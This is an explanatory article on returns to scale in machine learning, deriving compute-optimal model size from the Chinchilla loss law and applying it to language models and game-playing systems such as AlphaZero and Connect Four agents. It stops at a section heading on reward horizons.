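# Returns to scale in machine learning: why the optimal model size depends on the domain, and what this means for extrapolating trends

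## What are returns to scale, and how do they set the best model size?

Returns to scale in machine learning are the gains in performance that come from multiplying a model's size, its training data, or both by a given factor. They matter because a developer with a fixed amount of computing must choose between training a larger model on less data and training a smaller model on more. The best performance lies somewhere between the extremes, at a model size that differs between domains, which are kinds of data or tasks such as text, driving logs, or a board game. In 2021 it was suggested, alongside a dataset of parameter counts, that returns to scale explain the difference and that more complex domains should have smaller models. Testing this requires a formula for the best model size, which can be derived with a few lines of calculus once the returns have been measured.

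### Parameters, data, compute and loss

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and the size of the model, N, is the number of parameters. Training runs batches of examples through the network and, after each batch, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The amount of training data, D, is the number of examples, which are tokens (words or fragments of words) for a language model and frames or moves for a system that plays games.

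The loss measures how bad the predictions are. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. The loss can't reach zero, because the next word is never fully predictable.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). For the transformer, the design behind most current language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that the field still uses. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a prediction costs about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, 4N. Over D tokens this makes

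C ≈ 6ND.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore costs about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

### From factories to networks

A production function gives a factory's output for every combination of inputs, such as labour and machines. Economists find the factory's returns to scale by multiplying all the inputs by the same factor and comparing the output. If doubling every input doubles the output, returns to scale are constant. If output more than doubles, they are increasing, and if it less than doubles, they are decreasing. A factory with constant returns to scale can still have diminishing returns to a single input. If it keeps hiring people for the same ten machines, each new worker adds less output than the last, even though a second identical factory would double production.

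In machine learning the inputs are parameters and data, and the output is performance. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls predictably as long as parameters and data grow together, and that returns diminish when only one grows.

The analogy is inexact in two ways. First, performance has no natural unit, so whether returns count as "increasing" or "decreasing" depends on how one scores the model. A safer measure is how far the loss falls when the inputs are multiplied by a given factor. Second, a factory's costs are the sum of what it spends on workers and machines, whereas training compute is proportional to parameters times data. Doubling both inputs therefore doubles a factory's costs but quadruples training compute.

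### The loss law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and described their final losses with one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the error of an ideal predictor that captures the statistics of the text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for finite size, because a network with N parameters cannot represent the ideal predictor exactly, however long it trains. The third is the penalty for finite data. A and B set how large the two penalties are. The exponents α and β set how fast they shrink, since doubling N divides the size penalty by 2^α and doubling D divides the data penalty by 2^β. Together the penalties make up the reducible loss, and α and β are the returns to parameters and to data.

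*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the equation to the same runs and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.08, on top of a floor of 1.82. More than nine-tenths of the model's loss is therefore irreducible, and the trade-offs discussed below concern only the rest.

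### Deriving the best size

Fix the budget C. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, which must be C/(6N). Putting this into the loss law leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls because the model is larger, and the third rises because the same budget now pays for fewer tokens. The minimum lies where the slope is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

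Multiplying through by N and writing D for C/(6N) turns this into a balance:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best size, moving one per cent of the budget's reach from data to parameters lowers one penalty by exactly as much as it raises the other. Solving for N gives

N_opt = [(αA/βB)·(C/6)^β]^(1/(α+β))

This is the compute-optimal model size. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and a budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, it is about 73 billion parameters, trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter.

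The formula has the form N = kC^a. The size exponent, a = β/(α+β), sets how fast the best model size grows with the compute budget. The size coefficient, k = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · 6^(−a), sets how large the best model is at any given budget. A and B appear only in the coefficient, so two domains with the same α and β but different A and B would have parallel lines on a logarithmic plot of model size against compute. If their size exponents differ, the lines cross or diverge.

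At the optimal model size, the balance condition keeps the two penalties in a constant proportion. Their sum, the reducible loss, therefore falls at the same rate as A/N^α, which is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). For language, the refitted constants give an exponent of about −0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

A higher α lowers the size exponent a, so the best model size grows more slowly with compute in domains where extra parameters reduce the loss quickly. When the size penalty shrinks fast, a modest increase in N is enough to keep it in balance with the data penalty, and the rest of the added compute is better used for training on more data. The size exponent depends only on the ratio of α to β. If both doubled, the loss would fall twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, but the size exponent would not change. Overall returns to scale alone therefore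 don't determine how fast models should grow.

The number 6 also depends on an assumption about compute per parameter, sometimes called arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations per parameter in one pass through the model. For a standard transformer it is about 2 per token, but other designs differ. Kaplan and colleagues also tested recurrent transformers, which send their input through the same parameters several times. These did slightly better than ordinary transformers of equal N but used more compute per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models use less, because they send each token through only some of their parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that such models reach a very large size with relatively few operations. If a design needs q operations per parameter per training example instead of 6, then q replaces 6 in the formula. With a = 0.5, quadrupling q halves both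 the best model size and the best amount of data, provided A, B and the exponents stay the same (with re-used parameters, A probably does not). So a system can be small because each parameter takes a lot of compute to run, however complex its domain is.

### A worked example

If α and β both equal 1/3, which is close to their values for language, multiplying N and D by 8 divides each penalty by the cube root of 8, or 2, so the reducible loss halves. The compute required rises by a factor of 8 × 8, or 64. If output is defined as the inverse of the reducible loss, eight times the inputs yield only twice the output, which an economist would call decreasing returns to scale.

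Now change the domain. "Harder" will mean here that a model of the same size with the same amount of data has a higher reducible loss. A domain can be harder in this sense through a larger A, a larger B, or both, and with equal exponents of 1/3 the effects at a fixed compute budget are these:

| Change in the domain | Best model size | Best amount of data | Data-to-parameter ratio | Reducible loss at the optimum |
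|---|---|---|---|---|
| B doubles | 2.8 times smaller | 2.8 times larger | 8 times higher | 1.4 times higher |
| A doubles | 2.8 times larger | 2.8 times smaller | 8 times lower | 1.4 times higher |
| Both double | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 2 times higher |

The first two domains are equally hard as measured by the loss at the end of training, but the best model is nearly three times smaller than before in one and nearly three times larger in the other. A rise in E, which makes a domain less predictable in principle, does not change the best size. The best size therefore depends on why a domain is harder. It is smaller if models learn less from each example, and larger if the ideal predictor takes more parameters to approximate.

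The comparison also depends on whether compute or loss is held fixed. Suppose B doubles and the developer wants to return to the old reducible loss. The best way to do so is to train a model of the same size as in the easier domain on 8 times as much data, which takes 8 times the compute. In general, the best model size for a target loss depends on A and the two exponents, not on B. Domains that need more data therefore call for smaller models at equal compute, but not at equal loss. This distinction matters when comparing real systems, because developers in different fields have different budgets and targets.

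In the example, a model twice or half the optimal size has a reducible loss only 2.7% above the minimum, and an optimally sized model would have reached the same loss with about 15% less compute. For a model eight times too large or too small, the loss is 25% above the minimum, and an optimally sized model would have reached it with nearly three-quarters less compute. A developer who misses the optimum by a factor of two will hardly notice, so a factor of two between the sizes of two real systems is weak evidence that their optima differ.

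### Finding the optimum by experiment

Researchers have to measure A, B, α and β for each domain because nobody can predict them in advance. The most common way is the fixed-compute, or isoFLOP, method, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced as the second of their three approaches. It has three steps.

1. Choose a compute budget and train a series of models of different sizes, giving each one just enough data to use up the budget.
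2. Plot the final loss against the logarithm of model size. The points form a valley. Fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget.
3. Repeat for several budgets, plot the best sizes against compute on logarithmic axes, and draw a straight line. Its slope is the size exponent a, and its height gives the coefficient k.

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. The method is appealing largely because it needs no equation for the loss, and researchers have since applied it to driving, DNA, Atari games and other domains.

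Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the parabola method has a built-in error. The valley is a parabola only near its lowest point. When α and β differ, one side is steeper than the other, and the fitted parabola bottoms out slightly to one side of the real minimum. The shift is the same at every budget, so it affects only the coefficient and not the exponent. Czech and colleagues tested the method on noise-free data generated from Hoffmann and colleagues' published loss law. It recovered the exponent exactly but put the best number of tokens about 5% too low. When α was three times as large as β, the exponent was still exact, but the token count was about 23% too low. In real experiments, the sampled model sizes are often off-centre, with the true optimum near one end of the range, which is a further problem. For the published runs behind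 Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method recommends about 60% more tokens at the scale of the largest model than a direct fit of the loss law does. Because the valley is wide, this mistake would waste only 6.5% of the compute.

This method gives more trustworthy exponents than coefficients. That is a problem for comparing domains, because the coefficient determines which of two domains has the larger optimal model at today's budgets.

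### Two measurements for language: 0.73 and 0.50

Kaplan and colleagues made the first widely used measurement. They trained transformers from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on text from web pages and found that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73. On that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times larger on less than twice as much data. Developers followed this estimate when they trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model with 530 billion, all on roughly 300 billion tokens.

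Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50. They estimated it in three ways, getting 0.50 from the best loss along many training curves, 0.49 from the model size with the lowest loss at each of several fixed compute budgets, and 0.46 from fitting the loss law directly. With an exponent of 0.50, a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the data. To test the prediction, they trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same compute as Gopher. They named the model Chinchilla, and the paper now usually goes by that name too. Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

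Even a difference of 0.23 in the exponent changes the recommended model size by a factor of more than eight over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, so forecasts of model size are very sensitive to the exponent.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters. It normally climbs from zero during a short warmup and then decays until the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, about 130 billion tokens long, and recorded losses during training. Partway through such a run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than that of a run planned to end at that point. This effect is real, but it turned out to explain little of the gap.

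Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, settled most of the matter with more than 900 training runs. They first copied the setup of Kaplan and colleagues and got a similar answer. The right figure for comparison is 0.88, the raw exponent in the 2020 paper before a correction for batch size, the number of tokens between one adjustment of the parameters and the next, brought it to 0.73. Then they changed one thing at a time, on two collections of web text:

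| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest step comes from how Kaplan and colleagues counted. They left out the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and the compute used by the output layer, which turns numbers back into tokens. The omission is negligible in a large model, but it made the count about 90% too low in the smallest models of the experiment.

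The next correction concerns warmup, which the 2020 setup fixed at about 1.6 billion tokens. The best small models would have finished training before then, so they needed extra tokens to get past it. This inflated the best amount of data at low budgets. That amount then grew only slowly as budgets rose, so model size grew too fast. The last correction concerns batch size and other optimizer settings. With a batch of half a million tokens, a small model at its best size was updated only a few hundred times in its whole training. The learning-rate schedule did matter, but mainly through warmup. Decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed as the cause, moves the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reaches 0.50 with a constant learning rate.

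Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached the adjusted figure of 0.73 with almost no model training. In very small transformers, most parameters are in the embedding table, and the total count grows only as the cube root of the parameters outside it. The loss law's size penalty, which shrinks as N^(−α) in total parameters, therefore shrinks as N^(−α/3) in the non-embedding parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted. The size exponent becomes β/(α/3 + β), which is about 0.75 when α and β are equal. The models in the 2020 study were partly in this regime and partly beyond it. Pearce and Song used the loss law to simulate training curves across that range and got exponents of 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five models, none larger than 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they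 counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two studies attribute different shares of the discrepancy to each error, partly because they explain different exponents, 0.88 and 0.73. In both, each error is severe in small models and fades in large ones. Because the errors fade with scale, they tilt the fitted line, and the resulting prediction error grows with every order of magnitude of extrapolation. An error that stayed the same at every scale would have shifted the line up or down and changed only the coefficient, like the parabola error above. An exponent measured in any domain can be wrong for the same reason if the experiments were small and the tuning uneven.

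### How firm is 0.50?

The third approach of Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed with the other two. Its exponent of 0.46 had an implausibly narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a figure in the paper and repeated the fit. They obtained an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and a ratio of about 20, which agrees with the other two approaches. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the discrepancy arose because the fitting program averaged errors instead of adding them and stopped too early.

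Other datasets give similar exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.50 on a second collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures data in bytes, so the choice of tokens does not affect the count. It finds that the best ratio of data to parameters is constant across compute budgets in most configurations, as an exponent of 0.50 implies.

The form of the loss law is in more doubt than the exponent. The law adds the two penalties, so it predicts that an extra parameter lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model sees a billion tokens or a trillion. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found on two large grids of training runs that raising N and D together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Economists call such inputs complements. To account for this, Videau and colleagues raise the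 sum of the two penalties to a power, which they estimate at 0.31 to 0.45 on these grids. A power of 1 would give the additive law. On the original Chinchilla runs, the power is much closer to 1 and the additive law does about as well.

The formula for N_opt keeps its form after this change, because the N that minimizes the sum also minimizes any positive power of it. But the fitted constants change, and so does the recommended model size. On one of the two grids, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows under the corrected law but stays nearly flat under the additive law. One order of magnitude beyond the data, the two laws differ about tenfold. On the other grid, the ratio rises under the corrected law. Both grids consist of ordinary language models, so even within one domain the direction of the trend depends on the particular text and architecture.

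## Why were game-playing systems smaller than vision and language models?

Nearly all the measurements so far concern language. The suggestion that more complex domains have smaller models comes from *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published it in June 2021. It lists 139 systems built between 1952 and 2021, most of them neural networks for vision, language or games.

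### The 2021 dataset and its explanation

Game-playing systems had fewer parameters than vision systems, although both seemed to grow at a similar pace. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón had expected game-playing systems to be larger, because playing games seems more complicated. In hindsight, they wrote, returns to scale determine model size, and complex domains should have "lower effective model sizes" because models there are "more constrained in other ways".

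They didn't define "complex" or "effective model size", didn't name the other constraints, and ran no test. They seem to use "complex" for domains that people consider hard. Under the loss law, the explanation works only if examples in complex domains are less informative (a larger B) or each parameter takes more compute to run (a larger q), and if this outweighs any increase in A, since a larger A raises the optimal model size. Epoch AI listed a shortage of training data and higher compute per parameter among the possible reasons why vision models were smaller than language models, but didn't settle the question.

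The dataset is also a poor guide to optimal sizes. Its compilers chose systems by a subjective standard of notability, and they warn that the list is biased towards academic papers, papers in English, recent systems, and systems they found interesting. When a paper described several versions of a model, they usually took the main one or the largest. They also included many models whose developers wanted to see how large a model could get. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found that few language models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. They thought the most likely reasons were that models above 20 billion parameters need different ways of splitting the work across chips, and that after GPT-3 most researchers tried to beat it with a bigger model. Engineering constraints and competition can therefore noticeably affect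 model sizes even within one domain.

But a lack of money does not explain why the game systems were small. In an online discussion of the dataset, one reader pointed out that the largest experiments in AI had moved from vision (2012 to 2015) to games (2015 to 2019) and then to language. Total compute kept rising, but the largest models stopped growing during the games period. The reader cited AlexNet and AlphaZero as an example.

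### AlexNet and AlphaZero

AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, has about 60 million parameters. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 system that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, used almost 100,000 times as much training compute but has fewer parameters. A well-known replication of its design has roughly 20 million, according to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). AlphaZero therefore used around 300,000 times as much training compute per parameter as AlexNet.

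AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, a tree search explores possible continuations and runs the network on the positions it reaches. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would. AlphaZero plays millions of games against itself this way, and the network learns to predict the search's choices and the games' results.

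The readers proposed five reasons for the gap:

| Proposed reason | Rough size | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback comes only at the end of a long game | 100 | The domain |
| Convolutions use each parameter many times | 50 | Network design and board size |
| Total compute includes self-play and search | 160,000 network runs per game | Training method and accounting |
| Winning is not a differentiable objective | No estimate | Training method |
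| The network was too small for its compute | No estimate | The developers' choice |

The factor of 50 comes from how often the two networks reuse each parameter. A convolution applies the same small set of parameters at every point of an image or board. On a Go board of 19 × 19 points, each parameter is used in 361 multiplications and 361 additions, or 722 operations per run. Most of AlexNet's parameters are in fully connected layers, which use each parameter only once, so AlexNet averages only 10 to 15 operations per parameter. On the 8 × 8 board of chess, the same kind of convolutional layer performs 128 operations per parameter, and the factor drops to about 10.

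The first three rows multiply to 800 million, nearly 3,000 times the gap they are supposed to explain. Part of the excess is double counting, because the figure of 160,000 (800 simulations per move times about 200 moves per game) already includes the length of the game.

The published training figures allow a cleaner count. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, the Go version played 21 million games with 800 simulations per move. At 200 moves per game, that makes 3.4 trillion runs of the network. AlexNet went through 1.3 million images 90 times, and training on an image takes about as much compute as three runs, so its training was the equivalent of about 350 million runs. The ratio is roughly 10,000. Multiplying by 50 for the convolutions gives about 500,000, slightly more than the actual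 gap. Self-play, search and convolutions therefore account for the whole gap without the other reasons.

Whether to count self-play is in one sense a matter of accounting. The compute figure for AlexNet leaves out the work of taking and labelling the photographs, whereas the figure for AlphaZero includes generating its own data. If only the training updates count, and each position is used once, the gap in compute per parameter falls to a factor of about 2,000. But a developer with a fixed compute budget still has to run self-play, and every simulation takes more compute with a larger network, so self-play acts like a higher q. Each training position takes about 800 runs of the network for the search plus the equivalent of three for the update, which raises q by a factor of about 270, and the convolutions raise it by another factor of 50.

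With a size exponent of 0.5, as for language, these two factors make the best network about 115 times smaller at any given budget. AlphaZero used 100,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which calls for a network about 315 times larger. Together, these effects imply that AlphaZero should have been two to three times the size of AlexNet, but it was about a third of the size. That leaves a factor of about eight for the complexity of Go, mis-sizing and everything else. The estimate is crude, because it uses an exponent from language, assumes that AlexNet was the right size for its budget, and treats A and B as equal in both systems, but it accounts for most of the gap without any assumption about how complex Go is.

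Of the proposed reasons, only game length is a property of the domain itself. It would matter because a player that learns only at the end whether its moves were good gets one example from a whole game, which multiplies the amount of data it needs. AlphaZero is a poor test of this, because its search gives the network a training target at every move. The search also weakens the fourth explanation, that winning may not be differentiable, because the network is trained to match the search and predict the result, and ordinary gradient descent works for both.

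### Hex on boards of seven sizes

Jones varied the complexity of the game Hex by changing the size of the board. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same at every board size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and rated them with Elo, the system used for chess players, in which a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score ten times the opponent's.

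Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7, for a total increase of more than 100,000 times from the smallest board to the largest. On every board, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect. A game that is harder in this sense starts further from perfect play but improves at the same rate as compute grows.

Jones fitted no law for the best model size, but preliminary trials gave limits on network size and training samples for each board. The largest network had 4 layers of 2 neurons on the 3 × 3 board and 8 layers of 1,024 neurons on the 9 × 9 board, while the limit on training samples rose only fivefold, from 400 million to 2 billion. This is evidence against the 2021 explanation if performance is held fixed, because playing well on a larger board took a larger network. It doesn't settle what happens at equal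 compute, because the compute budgets grew with the boards.

The networks were also tiny by AlphaZero's standards. One with 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play on the 9 × 9 board.

### One line for Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022) found the missing law a year later, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, by training AlphaZero agents on two games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6 × 6 board, rotate one quarter of it after each placement, and try to line up five. The complexity measure that differs most between the games is the branching factor, the number of moves available in a position, which is at most 7 in Connect Four and at most 288 in Pentago.

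Neumann and Gros converted Elo ratings into a playing strength, defined so that a player's expected score is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. With plenty of training, strength grew with network size N as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. When the network had the best size for its compute C, strength grew as C^0.55 in both games. Equating the two relationships implies that the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62, in Connect Four and as C^0.63 in Pentago. The sizes of the strongest agents at each level of compute agreed with this prediction.

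The agents from both games also fell on a single line, so the size coefficient was about the same too. A forty-fold difference in branching factor did not change the size of the best network. This is the most direct evidence here against the 2021 explanation, but it applies only if complexity means branching factor. The two games are otherwise similar, with boards of 42 and 36 cells and average lengths of 25 and 17 moves.

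A third game, Oware, did not fit this pattern. Players sow and capture seeds around a board of twelve pits, and a game lasts about 100 moves. Oware's size exponent was only 0.49, but this is not good evidence that long games favour smaller networks. The exponent is the ratio of two measured relationships, and both are unreliable for Oware because the largest networks trained badly and played worse than medium-sized ones, while the others were still improving when training stopped.

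### Was AlphaZero too small?

Neumann and Gros extended their line to the compute budgets of AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, and found that both systems used much smaller networks than it predicts. If the line applies to them, DeepMind could have trained stronger players with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger. Neumann and Gros saw a possible sign of this in the published training curves, which show little improvement over a long final stretch, as happens when a network is too small for its compute budget.

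The researchers were right to be cautious about the extrapolation. Their networks were fully connected, with layers at most 256 neurons wide, so each parameter was used in one multiplication and one addition per run. In AlphaZero's convolutions on a Go board, each parameter is used in 361 of each. If only the number of operations changes, a size exponent of 0.62 makes the best network smaller by a factor of 361^0.62, or about 39. AlphaZero also ran 800 simulations per move, compared with 300 in the experiments, which adds another factor of 1.8. The combined factor is about 70, so nearly all of the apparent shortfall in Go could come from the computation each parameter requires. For chess, which has a smaller board, the same calculation gives about 24 and leaves a shortfall of up to a factor of four.

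This correction assumes that a shared parameter contributes as much as an unshared one, which nobody has measured for these games, and that the exponent of 0.62 is accurate. Neumann and Gros deliberately left most training settings untuned, and they point out that the first exponent for language fell after better tuning. The lower Oware exponent still puts AlphaZero below the line, but by much less. A smaller network can also search more positions in the time allowed for a move, which was a practical reason to keep it small.

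AlphaZero may therefore have been somewhat undersized, but the evidence doesn't support a factor of a hundred.

### Why larger networks help in some games and hurt in others

A follow-up paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), examines where the returns to network size come from. Zipf's law was first noticed in language. If words are ranked by how often they occur, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The positions in AlphaZero's games follow a similar law. Every game begins from the same position, a few openings recur often, and most later positions appear only once or twice. Random play gives nearly the same pattern, so the pattern comes from the way the game branches and has little to do with strategy.

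One theory of scaling laws in language holds that a model learns the most frequent patterns first and that each pattern takes up a fixed share of its capacity. A larger model also learns rarer patterns, but each additional pattern matters less, so returns diminish. The Connect Four agents partly fit the theory. Their errors were smallest on the most frequent positions, and larger networks had smaller errors overall. Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the agents chose their moves during play, within a range that did not make the moves worse. This changed how often positions recurred, and the returns to network size also changed.

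Complexity can also mean the time a conventional solver needs to find the correct result from a position. The frequent opening positions take the solver longest because so much of the game lies ahead, yet the networks did best on them. How often a position occurs therefore seems to matter more for what a network learns than how hard the position is to solve.

In Oware and checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games remove pieces until few remain, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty boards. These endings are easy to play and very common in the training data. The larger Oware networks predicted the endings better and the openings worse, and the largest one learned to predict the openings early in training but later lost that ability. Neumann and Gros suspect this happens because the value of an opening position keeps changing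 as the players improve, while the value of an ending stays the same.

This is the closest thing in the board-game experiments to a model that is "constrained in other ways". A set of Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the constraint isn't a fixed limit of the domain. It is also unlikely to explain AlphaZero's size, because Go and chess games usually end with many pieces still on the board and so lack the small set of common endings that seems to cause the problem.

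### The same game with and without search

The complexity of chess probably doesn't explain why AlphaZero's network was small, because chess programs have benefited from much larger networks. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters that learned from 10 million annotated human games and played without search. The larger models were stronger on every measure. The largest, with more than ten times as many parameters as AlphaZero's network, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people.

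Search can substitute for parameters. A network without search has to contain what a search would otherwise work out during play, so the ideal predictor is harder to approximate and A is larger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network of 6.3 million parameters that learned by self-play in two and a half days on eight GPUs. It was rated 1,658 on its own and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. A larger version caught up with it but didn't overtake it in the training time available, so the small network was at least a sensible choice for that amount of training.

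The supply of data can also limit a chess model. The model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) had 355 million parameters and was trained for about 40 passes over its collection of human games. It was limited mainly by the number of such games online, and doubling its size did little to improve its predictions of human moves.

Models that imitate human players can also be compared with language models on nearly equal terms, because they need no compute for self-play. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to predict the controller inputs of people playing the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. At compute budgets between about 5 × 10^15 and 2 × 10^16 FLOPs, its fitted law gives an optimal size of 1.8 to 4.2 million parameters, with a size exponent of 0.63. The refitted Chinchilla constants give 5 to 11 million for a language model at the same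 budgets, so the game model is only about three times smaller. Both estimates are extrapolations. The smallest game model tested was the best at every budget, so the optimum lies somewhere below the tested range, and the language constants come from much larger runs.

Two video games can differ from each other by more than that. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents by trial and error on Starpilot, a simple shooting game, and Craftax, in which the player must explore, fight and descend through a series of levels. The size exponents were almost the same, 0.44 and 0.43, but at 10^18 FLOPs the best network for Craftax was about 14 times smaller than the best one for Starpilot.

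This result appears to match what the 2021 explanation predicts, if a complex game is one that calls for a wide range of skills, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of its input format. Zheng and colleagues measured size in operations per frame and used a different network for each game. The Starpilot network ran convolutions over an image, while the Craftax network read a symbolic description of the map, which takes far less processing.

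Craftax did show one way a game can temporarily favour a smaller network. When compute rose from 10^14 to 3 × 10^14 FLOPs, a small network overtook a larger one, which regained its lead only at 10^15. Over that range, the agents learned to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward than fighting, and stopped fighting. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the agents needed no extra capacity because they were swapping one skill for another, so the smaller network had the advantage of seeing more frames for the same compute.

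## Does delayed reward make smaller models optimal?

AlphaZero's search provides feedback at every move, but other systems learn from rewards alone. For these systems, even a domain with simple rules can be complex in that feedback arrives late. There is a plausible mechanism by which this delay favours smaller models.

### How delay adds noise

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment such as a game, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A language model in ordinary training is shown the right answer after every token, but an agent receives only a score, which may come long after the actions that earned it. Working out which actions were responsible is called the credit assignment problem.

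Policy gradients, a common family of algorithms, handle the problem crudely. They add up the rewards that came after an action and make the action more likely if the total was higher than expected. That total also depends on luck and on the agent's later actions. These influences average out over many attempts, but they make the total from any single attempt noisy, and the noise grows with the number of steps the total covers. The horizon length is the number of steps between an action and the feedback used to judge it.

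Averaging over c times as many samples divides the variance of the noise by c. If a longer horizon multiplies that variance by c, the agent needs c times as much data to learn the same thing, whatever the size of its network. Training with compute C then achieves only what C/c achieved before, so the best model size falls from kC^a to k(C/c)^a. If a is 0.5, needing a hundred times as much data makes the best model ten times smaller. The exponent stays the same, but the coefficient falls. As in any domain that needs more data, the best size for a given level of performance doesn't change.

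### A measure of performance that scales smoothly

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this mechanism in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They first needed a substitute for the loss, because the usual measure in reinforcement learning, the average reward per episode (one play-through), doesn't improve smoothly. In the shooting game StarPilot, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It takes some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more skill to average 15 or 20. The learning curve therefore has bends that come from the scoring rules, not from the network.

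Their remedy, intrinsic performance, replaces the score with the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach it. If the cheapest way to average 15 points takes 10^15 FLOPs, then every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, however it was trained. On this scale the best achievable performance rises in a straight line with compute by definition, and what remains to be measured is how performance depends on model size and data. Hilton and colleagues found that it follows a law much like the one for language:

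I^(−p) = (N_c/N)^α + (E_c/E)^β

Here I is intrinsic performance and E is the number of environment interactions, which replaces D (the earlier law used E for the irreducible loss). The constants N_c and E_c set how large the two penalties are. The definition of I fixes the power p through 1/p = 1/α + 1/β. The best model size balances the two penalties as before, so the size exponent is again β/(α+β).

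Intrinsic performance can't predict what score a model will reach with more compute, because it only ranks scores that some model has already reached. Zheng and colleagues instead used an Elo rating for single-player games. They ran every pair of agents on the same 1,024 reserved levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings fitted to small runs predicted performance at ten times the compute far better than average rewards did.

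### A digit task with an adjustable horizon

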